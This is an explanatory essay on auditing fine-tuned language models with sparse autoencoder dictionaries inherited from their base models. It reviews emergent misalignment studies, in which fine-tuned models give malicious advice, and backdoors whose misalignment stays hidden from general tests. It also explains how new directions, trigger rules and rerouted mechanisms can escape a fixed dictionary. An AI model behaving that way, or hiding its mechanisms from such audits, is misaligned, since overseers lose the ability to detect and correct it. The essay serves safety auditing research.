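# Auditing fine-tuned models with dictionaries inherited from their base models

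## Sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning and why auditors reuse a dictionary

Auditing a language model means checking it for harmful behaviour and, where possible, tracing that behaviour to a cause inside the model. Often the model is fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model, its parent, further on a smaller set of examples. The auditor then has both models and sometimes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that a laboratory trained on the parent or on a still earlier version. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few entries of a large dictionary, and many of those entries have a readable meaning. An auditor who applies the old SAE unchanged to the fine-tuned model is using an inherited dictionary. This takes less computation than training a new SAE and is often informative, but the dictionary was trained before the fine-tuning.

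Auditing with an inherited dictionary is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a common reason for studying these mechanisms: safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while that serves some other aim. In the best-known audit with an inherited dictionary, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced malicious answers from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o to a handful of dictionary entries, as reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

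### Activations, features and the SAE

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input, computes something and adds the result back. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The values at one layer and one token form an activation. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

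Single numbers in that list rarely mean anything. The working hypothesis is that a model represents a property of the text, such as being in French or being sarcastic, as a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the property is stronger. Such a property is called a feature. A model seems to represent far more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap and have to be separated.

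An SAE attempts this with two steps. Let x be an activation with n numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list f, with M entries, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most entries of f to zero. The second line expands to x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a column of D, a fixed direction. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with an activation value fᵢ on each token and a decoder direction dᵢ. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately distinguish latents from features, because the SAE learns the latents and they may not match the features that the model itself uses. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

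Designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Early SAEs set negative entries to zero and added a penalty on the total size of f, which had the side effect of shrinking every active entry. The JumpReLU rule in *Gemma Scope* gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it, with the training loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ counts the active latents and λ sets the price of each one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a blunter rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest. The penalty then becomes unnecessary, and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is of this type: 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any token.

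The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and it is not negligible even on the model the SAE was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's output in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

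After training, the latents have numbers but no labels. To label one, an investigator collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used another language model to do this. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text, picked 40 short snippets that activated each latent, marked the active tokens and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a description. It described a latent that was active on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat" as responding to words of directional movement, often a return. A scoring model then used each description to predict which other snippets would activate the latent.

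These labels can mislead. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be crisp but miss many of the latent's other activations. Gao and colleagues discuss the opposite fault, where a latent active on "don't stop" and "can't stop" is labelled "stop" and still scores well. In an audit, a label written for the parent model may also not fit the fine-tuned model, which may activate the latent on other text, so the auditor has to check again.

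### Narrow fine-tuning and two ways it goes wrong

Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples come from one small domain, such as Python code or medical advice. It need not touch most of the model. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the trainer freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to add to it. In the smallest case, rank 1, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + uvᵀ

with u and v single vectors. The adapter measures how far its input points along v and adds that much of u to the output. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means learning 8,192 numbers in place of 16.8 million. Later layers can still turn that one push into many different changes.

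Fine-tuning on narrowly bad data can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and the resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

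Others soon reproduced the effect with different data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, and when they asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 percent. Wang and colleagues also report that Turner and colleagues produced the effect with only a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. Turner's group was building model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that others can test detection methods on them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still dispute why such narrow data generalises so widely, partly because each explanation is based on a different mix of models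 and datasets.

A backdoor is a behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an example that overlaps with emergent misalignment, in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or a certain context are present. Diluting the bad data with good data, or fine-tuning on benign data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training examples. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may therefore find nothing wrong in the answers, and may find nothing unusual in the activations either.

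### Steering and model diffing

Steering tests what a direction does by adding it to, or subtracting it from, the activations of a running model. The usual form is

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation, d is a latent's decoder direction and α sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the feature. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives a simple case. A Qwen3 model kept slipping into Chinese while answering in English; the team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, subtracted its direction, and the slips stopped. Directions from a parent can also keep their effect after fine-tuning. When *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* applied an honesty direction from the original Llama model to the misaligned one, the rate of misaligned answers dropped from 40.7 to 24.2 percent with one steering method and 20.8 with another. The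 old direction clearly still worked, although about half the misalignment remained. And a successful steering test shows that a direction can change behaviour, which is weaker than showing that fine-tuning acted through it.

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which lets a programmer review the changed lines without rereading the whole program, and points out that behavioural tests require some idea of what to look for. To compare models with an inherited dictionary, an auditor runs both on the same text, encodes both sets of activations with the same SAE, averages each latent over all the tokens and subtracts the parent's average from the fine-tuned model's. The difference is the latent's activation shift, and sorting the latents by it gives a list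 of candidates to read and steer. Other methods train a new dictionary for the comparison. One of these is the crosscoder, which learns from both models jointly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that existing crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning because the changes are so localised.

### Why auditors reuse a dictionary

The obvious reason to reuse a base model's dictionary is that training new SAEs for every fine-tune would take too much compute and storage. The *Gemma Scope* suite, more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes for the successor suite. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the compute required as a major barrier to wider use of SAEs, since each layer usually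 needs its own SAE and larger models have more and wider layers.

But an auditor rarely needs a whole suite, and for a single layer, the expense of training a new SAE is now a weaker reason to reuse an old one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for Qwen3-8B trained on different amounts of text. One design scored 0.984 with 5 million tokens and 0.989 with 500 million on "loss recovered", a measure of how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's output. This kind of score is lenient, though. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent on a version of it, even though GPT-4 running on that dictionary's output predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

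Auditors also reuse a dictionary because its latents are already labelled. This saves little money, since Paulo and colleagues put the price of labels at about $200 per million latents in 2024. It takes longer to rebuild the accumulated knowledge of which labels held up when checked and which directions change behaviour under steering.

The best reason, to my mind the only one that cheaper training would not erode, is comparability.

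When an auditor applies the same SAE to the parent and the fine-tuned model, latent 10 has the same decoder direction in both cases, so the auditor can subtract one reading from the other. Two separately trained SAEs have no such match between their latents, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* notes in its subtitle that good functional scores do not guarantee reproducible features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a frozen SAE as a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes the same argument, that any change in the latents must come from the model because the SAE stays fixed. This is right, but a model can also change in ways that leave the latents almost unchanged.

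### A dictionary from the base model or from the parent

"The SAE from before fine-tuning" can mean a dictionary trained on the base model or one trained on the assistant built from it, and the literature often conflates the two. Developers train modern chat models in at least two stages, first training a base model on a vast body of text and then turning it into an assistant through instruction tuning and safety training. The fine-tuning under audit usually comes after both stages, so the parent model is the assistant.

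Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their SAE on the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training, because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form during pre-training. They then applied it to the chat model and its misaligned descendants. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* started from Gemma 3 1B IT and used SAEs trained on that same model, which it calls "base" even though it is instruction-tuned. The choice often depends on which SAEs are available. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used base-model SAEs on a chat version of Gemma 2 because no others existed for it, and *Qwen-Scope* offers base-model SAEs for six of its seven models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the ground that they are closer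 to what people deploy.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took a middle course in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained the base-model SAEs further on conversations with the instruction-tuned models, which keeps the two sets of latents directly comparable.

A base-model dictionary predates both chat training and the later fine-tuning, so it may have no latent for a feature that chat training created. If the later fine-tuning amplifies such a feature, it will look new to an auditor even though the parent chat model already had it. A dictionary trained on the parent avoids this confusion, provided that it fits the parent well.

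### Mechanisms that the dictionary predates

Either kind of dictionary contains directions that an earlier model used. If fine-tuning causes harm by strengthening one of these directions, the matching latent should show a large activation shift, and its label may even explain the behaviour. Fine-tuning could also create a direction that the earlier model did not use, or a new rule linking directions that it did use, such as one that turns on deception whenever a certain phrase appears. The SAE had no chance to learn a latent for the new direction, and a list of latents does not by itself reveal a rule that connects them.

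Lieberum and colleagues speculate that instruction tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. That would be reassuring for most uses of an SAE, but less so for an audit, because a feature that hardly affects average prediction can still matter a great deal for safety. The auditor therefore has to ask at each step, from choosing the dictionary to wording the result, whether fine-tuning could have created a mechanism that drives the behaviour but goes undetected because the dictionary predates it.

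## What a fixed dictionary can show of a changed model, and what it can hide

An auditor who runs the parent and the fine-tuned model on the same text gets two activations for every token. The inherited SAE splits each of them into a decoded part and a reconstruction error. Let x be the parent's activation, f its latents and e its error, and let a prime mark the fine-tuned model's versions:

x = Df + c + e

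x′ = Df′ + c + e′

The dictionary is the same in both lines, so the offset c cancels on subtraction:

x′ − x = D(f′ − f) + (e′ − e)

The change in an activation is therefore the decoded change in latents plus the change in reconstruction error. This equation is exact, and it also holds for averages over many tokens, where the entries of f′ − f become the activation shifts.

The usual ranking of latents uses only the change in their activations, f′ − f. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activations rose on 44 test prompts and steered with the top 1,000. This ranking excluded latents whose activations fell and ignored the change in error, e′ − e. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also include the latents whose activations fell most, but they too leave out the error.

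Feeding x′ − x directly into the SAE saves a step but gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They took a difference vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from pairs of prompts on Gemma 2 2B and encoded it. The most active latent had a value of 95.04, but the same latent had a value of 89.06 when they encoded a vector of zeros. The encoder's offsets compensate for a component that every normal activation contains. Subtraction removes that component, so the encoding almost entirely reflected the offsets. An SAE also can't give a latent a negative value, so any latent that was less active on the corrigible prompts came out as zero. That was true of 51.2 percent of the latents involved. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation first and subtracting afterwards,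 which avoids both problems but introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one.

### A worked example

Suppose that three latents have decoder directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The encoder simply measures how far the activation extends along each, and in the parent all three measurements are zero. Fine-tuning then creates a new direction, an equal mixture of the three, and pushes the activation 0.6 along it:

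x′ − x = 0.6 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/√3

Each latent receives 0.6/√3, or 0.346. If the SAE has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, none of them becomes active. The decoded change is then zero, so the whole push is left in the reconstruction error and does not appear in a ranking of latents by activation shift.

With a threshold of 0.2, all three latents become active at 0.346. Their decoded sum reconstructs the push exactly, so the error doesn't change. The auditor sees slight increases in three latents, whose labels might concern tax law, birdsong and German verbs, but no latent for the direction that fine-tuning created. The only clue to that direction is that the three rise by the same amount on the same tokens.

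Under a TopK rule, the outcome depends on what else is active. If only one of the three is among the k largest, the SAE recovers a third of the squared length, leaving an error of length 0.49.

Thresholds can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the parent's activation already extended 0.4 along d₁, just under the 0.5 threshold. The push takes it to 0.746, so the latent's value jumps from zero to 0.746, more than twice the real change of 0.346. The extra 0.4 was previously part of the error and is now counted in the latent.

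The dilution gets worse as a direction spreads over more latents. If it spreads evenly over m orthogonal latents, its cosine with each is 1/√m, which is 0.1 for 100 latents. A push of length 0.6 along that direction then adds 0.06 to each latent, and the push would have to be longer than 5 for any of them to pass a threshold of 0.5.

### Why an overcomplete dictionary can still miss a direction

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more latents than the activation has dimensions. For Qwen3-8B, any 4,096 linearly independent decoder directions can rebuild every possible activation if the coefficients can take any value. In that sense, fine-tuning cannot create a direction that the dictionary cannot represent. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) points out that an overcomplete dictionary can write the same activation in infinitely many ways, so the SAE needs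 some further principle to choose among them.

That principle is sparsity. An SAE may use only a few latents per token, and only with positive values. With k = 64, it can rebuild an activation exactly only if at most 64 decoder directions can be combined to produce everything the model represents on that token. The new direction in the worked example needs three latents where a dictionary trained after fine-tuning might need one, which leaves fewer latents for the rest of the activation.

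The encoder is a further obstacle because it computes only one weighted sum per latent and applies the sparsity rule, rather than searching for the best sparse code. Its weights were learned from the training activations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse code, even where the problem has a unique solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that knowing the right dictionary would not be enough either, citing earlier work in which a network needed a specialised recurrent design to learn good codes for a fixed, known dictionary, even when it was trained on the correct codes.

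A better encoder would probably not solve the auditor's problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code afresh for each input. On synthetic data with known features, the failures remained. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, recovery was nearly perfect, which showed that the learned directions were wrong. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports a similar search with existing dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 9B, which cut the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent.

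The dictionary may lack latents even for features the base model already had. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. TopK recovered 43 percent, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 fits to other synthetic data that reconstructed it almost perfectly. None recovered the full dictionary, and the typical best match to a true feature had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7. Synthetic data is simpler than a language model, and in the first test TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the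 directions when all were equally common. Still, an auditor could miss a rare feature that the base model always had as easily as one that fine-tuning created.

### Six kinds of change

**An old feature grows stronger.** Inherited dictionaries work best in this case. The auditor sees one or a few large activation shifts in latents with sensible labels, reconstruction error barely changes, and steering along such a latent raises the behaviour in the parent and lowers it in the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent fits this description. Their top-ranked latents increased so consistently that the average increase over a single prompt could separate misaligned models from aligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models, where fine-tuning amplified latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation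 and roleplay.

But a new direction can produce similar results if it lies close to an old one, so the ranking alone is not enough to tell the two possibilities apart. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.7 with an existing latent, it raises that latent by 70 percent of its own strength, and the change appears under the latent's old label. The remaining component, about 0.71 of the new direction's length, goes to other latents or to the error.

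**A new direction spreads thinly over many latents.** The auditor then sees many small shifts in latents with unrelated labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that between 7 and 27 percent of latents shifted at all after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. It selected around 30 candidates per model for steering. If a new direction were spread over 100 latents, probably none of them would make such a list. If one did, steering with it would move the model only slightly along the new direction, and the auditor could reasonably discard it as irrelevant.

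Good reconstruction does not prove that an old dictionary has a latent for a given mechanism. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with decoder directions that started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which limited how far training could move them. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for normal SAEs, and their latents scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. An old dictionary may similarly reconstruct most of an activation with latents that get plausible labels, even if it has no latent for the mechanism involved.

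**A new direction can fall below the thresholds or outside the top k.** The change then appears only in the error. OpenAI's dictionary keeps the top 64 latents on each token, so a new direction whose best latent ranks 65th is missing from that token's latents. A latent that has grown stronger can also push an unrelated one out of the top 64, and the auditor then sees a fall in a feature that the model represents as strongly as before.

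*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) documented a feature going missing in this way, though in crosscoders, which give each latent a separate decoder direction for each model. The training penalty could shrink a latent's decoder direction for the base model to zero even when the base model used the feature, leaving the missing information in the reconstruction error for the base model. An auditor who looked only at the latents would have concluded that chat training had created the feature.

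**A latent can keep its label but change its role.** Suppose a latent activates on requests for medical advice, and later layers in the parent produce cautious answers to them. If fine-tuning changes those layers so that the answers become reckless, the latent can keep its harmless label and activate exactly as before on a given text. The auditor could catch this by steering both models in the same direction with that latent and comparing the results, but the usual procedure steers the parent up and the fine-tuned model down.

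A related problem arises when a feature changes direction. Taras Kutsyk, a scholar in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, raised it in an online discussion of his team's experiments with SAEs on fine-tuned models. If a latent from the base SAE stops activating in the fine-tuned model, he remarked, either the feature now has a different direction or the model no longer recognises it, and one SAE isn't enough to determine which. For example, if a feature of strength 0.8 rotates by 60 degrees, its old latent receives an input of only 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent's activation is zero, just as it would be if the feature had disappeared. The SAE's reconstruction error could differ between the two cases, since a feature that has moved still adds something to the model's activation, but that difference wouldn't identify the feature.

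Kutsyk's remedy is to train a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and match its latents to the base SAE's by when they activate. A latent in the second SAE with no match would be new, assuming that the base SAE had found all of the base model's features. He calls this a pretty strong assumption, and the recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues measured make it look even stronger.

Fine-tuning can add a rule that connects features the base model already had. For example, a backdoor might raise a deception feature by 5 whenever a certain phrase appears, where the base model's dictionary already has one latent for the phrase and another for deception. The dictionary can then represent both without a new direction. Neither latent changes on text without the phrase. If the phrase occurs on one token in 10,000, the deception latent's average rises by 0.0005, which is easy to miss among ordinary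 changes. If the auditor happens to test the right phrase, the deception latent rises, but the phrase latent has the same value in both models. Ranking latents by how much they changed would then reveal the deception but not what triggers it. To find the rule, the auditor would have to check which latents are active together.

The SAE may also encode a new combination of features incorrectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on examples where features 1 and 2 occurred together, and features 2 and 3, then tested them on features 1 and 3. The SAEs recovered the features less well in the unseen pair, because a fixed encoder is fitted to the combinations in its training data. Similarly, the parent model may never have produced the features for a trigger phrase and deception together.

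**The change lies at a later layer.** An activation at layer 20 depends only on the text and the first 20 layers. If fine-tuning altered only later layers, the fine-tuned model's activation x′ equals the base model's x on the same text, so the latents and the reconstruction error are unchanged. If each model instead writes its own answer, the latents will differ because the words differ, even though the first 20 layers are the same.

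A change in an earlier layer usually reaches the SAE because the residual stream carries it forward, but the layers in between may have transformed it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found its clearest patterns in the middle layers. Early layers mostly showed features of prompt structure, and late layers mostly showed features of output structure. The middle is therefore a sensible place for an auditor with one dictionary to look, but finding nothing there is only weak evidence that later layers are unchanged.

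### When training blocks the known latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, compared the result with the original model using an SAE at layer 20, and picked 20 latents that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving those latents in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40 percent to 2.8 percent, although 12 percent of answers became incoherent. With more passes, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties.

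They considered three explanations for the misalignment's return: the latents' meanings had drifted, the misalignment had moved to other directions at the same layer, or later layers had learned to produce it. To test the last, they froze every layer after 20, and the misalignment still returned. They also replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation with the parent's on each generated token, which eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present at layer 20, outside the 20 latents they had penalised.

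Ustaomeroglu and Qu had weaker evidence against drift in meaning, mainly that the SAE still reconstructed activations well. But SAEs reconstruct well even when their directions must stay near a random start, so this doesn't show that the latents kept their roles. There is better evidence that the model used other directions. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again, they found new latents in the same dictionary that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The old dictionary could therefore still be used to find at least part of the rerouted mechanism. But the penalty pushed the model away from the first 20 latents, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, so the experiment shows that such rerouting is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

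### What reconstruction error contains

The error is far too regular to be random noise, which an auditor could safely ignore. Engels and colleagues took SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted a linear map from each activation to its error, and checked the map on held-out activations. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and a similar fit explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's size. The researchers conclude that there are large subspaces, sets of related directions, that the SAEs mostly fail to learn.

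The part of the error that a linear map can predict seems to contain features that a larger SAE would capture. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew wider, which suggests that scaling alone won't remove it. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the differences were modest. The SAE for the predictable part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, against 59 percent for the other, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

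Subject matter affects the error too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable structure in the error, presumably medical features that they had no latents for. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) starts from the same idea and trains a second SAE on the first one's error. So when a model has been fine-tuned on medical advice, some of the structure in its error comes from the subject and was already in the parent's error, and only the difference e′ − e can show what fine-tuning changed.

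Minder and colleagues measured how much of the new behaviour from chat training can sit in that difference, using crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They built hybrid activations, ran them through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones. Over full responses, combining the chat model's decoded part with the base model's error closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models. The opposite hybrid, with the base model's decoded part and the chat model's error, closed slightly more. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they are not shares of a whole. Over the first few tokens of a response, the hybrid with the chat model's decoded part closed 78 percent of the gap, and the one with its error closed much less.

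Chat training changes a model far more than narrow fine-tuning does, so the proportions may differ in an audit. But those crosscoders were trained on both models, and their error still contained about as much of the behavioural difference as their latents did. An inherited dictionary was never trained on the fine-tuned model's activations, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

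The error can also contain information that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained simple classifiers called linear probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model. On new kinds of jailbreak, probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse than probes trained on the raw activations. The SAE had evidently discarded useful information, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts rather than as a feature that an SAE should have found.

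An overall reconstruction score is a poor way to detect such a loss. Suppose the parent's error has length 10 and fine-tuning adds a push of length 0.6 at right angles to it, all of which goes into the error. The new length is √(100 + 0.36), or about 10.02, an increase of 0.2 percent that would hardly change the score. But if the push is the same on every token, the auditor can recover the full 0.6 by subtracting the parent's average error vector from the fine-tuned model's.

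## Choosing the dictionary and testing whether it still fits

Auditors rarely train their own dictionaries, so they usually start with the ones laboratories have released. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for all 36 layers, but they were trained on the base model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* provides SAEs for the instruction-tuned model, which is more likely to be the parent of an audited model, but only for the first nine layers. An auditor studying layer 20 therefore has to use the base-model dictionary or train a new one.

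### The model and the text behind a dictionary

A dictionary trained on the parent covers more of what chat training added than one trained on the base model. It also gives a fair baseline, because the auditor can compare its error on the fine-tuned model with its error on the parent. A base-model dictionary is often the only one available for a given layer. It is useful even when a parent dictionary exists, because the auditor can apply it to the base model, the parent and the fine-tuned model to see whether a latent became more active during chat training or only afterwards.

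The training text is a separate choice from the model, and the name "instruct SAE" doesn't specify it. The SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 were trained on the model's activations on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that includes few conversations. Web text covers more subjects, but conversations contain the refusals, apologies and formatting markers that a chat model regularly produces, and an audit usually concerns behaviour in conversation.

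In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured how much SAEs improve when trained on better-matched text. They built classifiers that recognise AI-written text from the latents of the Gemma 2 2B base model, first with the released SAEs and then after training those SAEs further on text from the detection task. On an unseen test set, the classifier's AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) rose from 94.2 to 95.9. When the classifier could use only latents with reliable labels, it rose from 88.2 to 95.3. The extra training seems to have helped most with the latents that people can read, which are the ones an auditor needs.

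### Layer and width

Inherited dictionaries tend to fit better in the middle layers, where persona-like features are also clearest, than near the output. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DLM-Scope* on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions and inserted each into the instruction-tuned model. The two SAEs performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base-model SAE degraded the model's predictions more, most clearly while the model was answering instructions.

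This is one model with an unusual design, but it suggests a trade-off. Late layers contain more of what fine-tuning changed, but an inherited dictionary is least likely to have the right directions there. An auditor who can examine two layers should probably choose one from the middle of the network and one from late in it, and check the dictionary's fit at each.

The argument for a wide dictionary is that narrow ones lump unrelated concepts together. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examined latents that switched on or off when the author pushed activations along the main directions of a fine-tuning update. At layer 22, after training on tool use, 42.5 percent of these latents concerned irrelevant trivia with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, compared with 12 percent with one of 262,000. After safety training, the share was 40 percent with the narrower dictionary and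 10 percent with the wider one, though this was a difference of only four latents versus one. After training on logical inference, it was 30 percent with both.

Wide dictionaries also have drawbacks. They can split one broad feature into many narrow latents, so one large activation shift becomes several small ones. The Qwen3 SAEs for attention outputs also recovered the model's performance less steadily with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 at the same sparsity. A wide dictionary is still better for reading labels, as long as the auditor adds up the shifts of related latents before dismissing them as small.

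### Three measures of fit

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the variance explained is 1 − FVU. Definitions vary. *DLM-Scope* divides by the mean of ‖x‖² without subtracting the average first, which makes the same SAE look better. Suppose the average activation has squared length 90, the activations' mean squared distance from it is 10, and the SAE's mean squared error is 2. The formula above gives 20 percent unexplained, and the version without subtraction gives 2 percent.

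Variance explained treats all directions alike, whether or not the model uses them. The splice test measures the effect on the model instead. The auditor replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much the prediction loss rises:

ΔL = L(x̂) − L(x)

The raw rise in loss, ΔL, is more informative than the "loss recovered" score, which measures that rise as a share of the rise caused by replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing does so much damage that almost any SAE scores well. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues measured a loss of 1.70 for Mistral-7B-Instruct running normally and 10.37 with zeros. On that scale, an SAE can score 99 percent and still raise the loss by 0.087, which increases perplexity by about 9 percent.

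The remaining measure is the average number of active latents per token. With a JumpReLU dictionary, unfamiliar activations may push many latents over their thresholds, or very few, and either is a warning. A TopK dictionary such as *Qwen-Scope* keeps a fixed number of latents (50 or 100, depending on the version), so any misfit has to appear in the reconstruction error.

The measures can disagree. In the Qwen3 suite, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly affected the variance explained but generally reduced the splice loss. An auditor therefore needs all three measures for both the parent and the fine-tuned model, taken on the same text. That text should include a batch of ordinary web text and a batch of answers in which the fine-tuned model misbehaves. The difference between the models' scores matters more than either score, because a base-model dictionary may already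 fit the parent badly.

It also helps to record the squared error itself. If fine-tuning raises the variance from 100 to 125 and the squared error from 20 to 25, the FVU stays at 20 percent even though the SAE's error has grown by a quarter.

To find out whether a latent still affects behaviour in the later model, the auditor has to steer with it, because none of these scores measures that. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with a latent from one of the base-model SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*. He tried 30 questions that the model had been answering wrongly, and on all of them the most likely next word became the start of a refusal. Only about a third of such openings led to actual refusals.

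### How well dictionaries transfer

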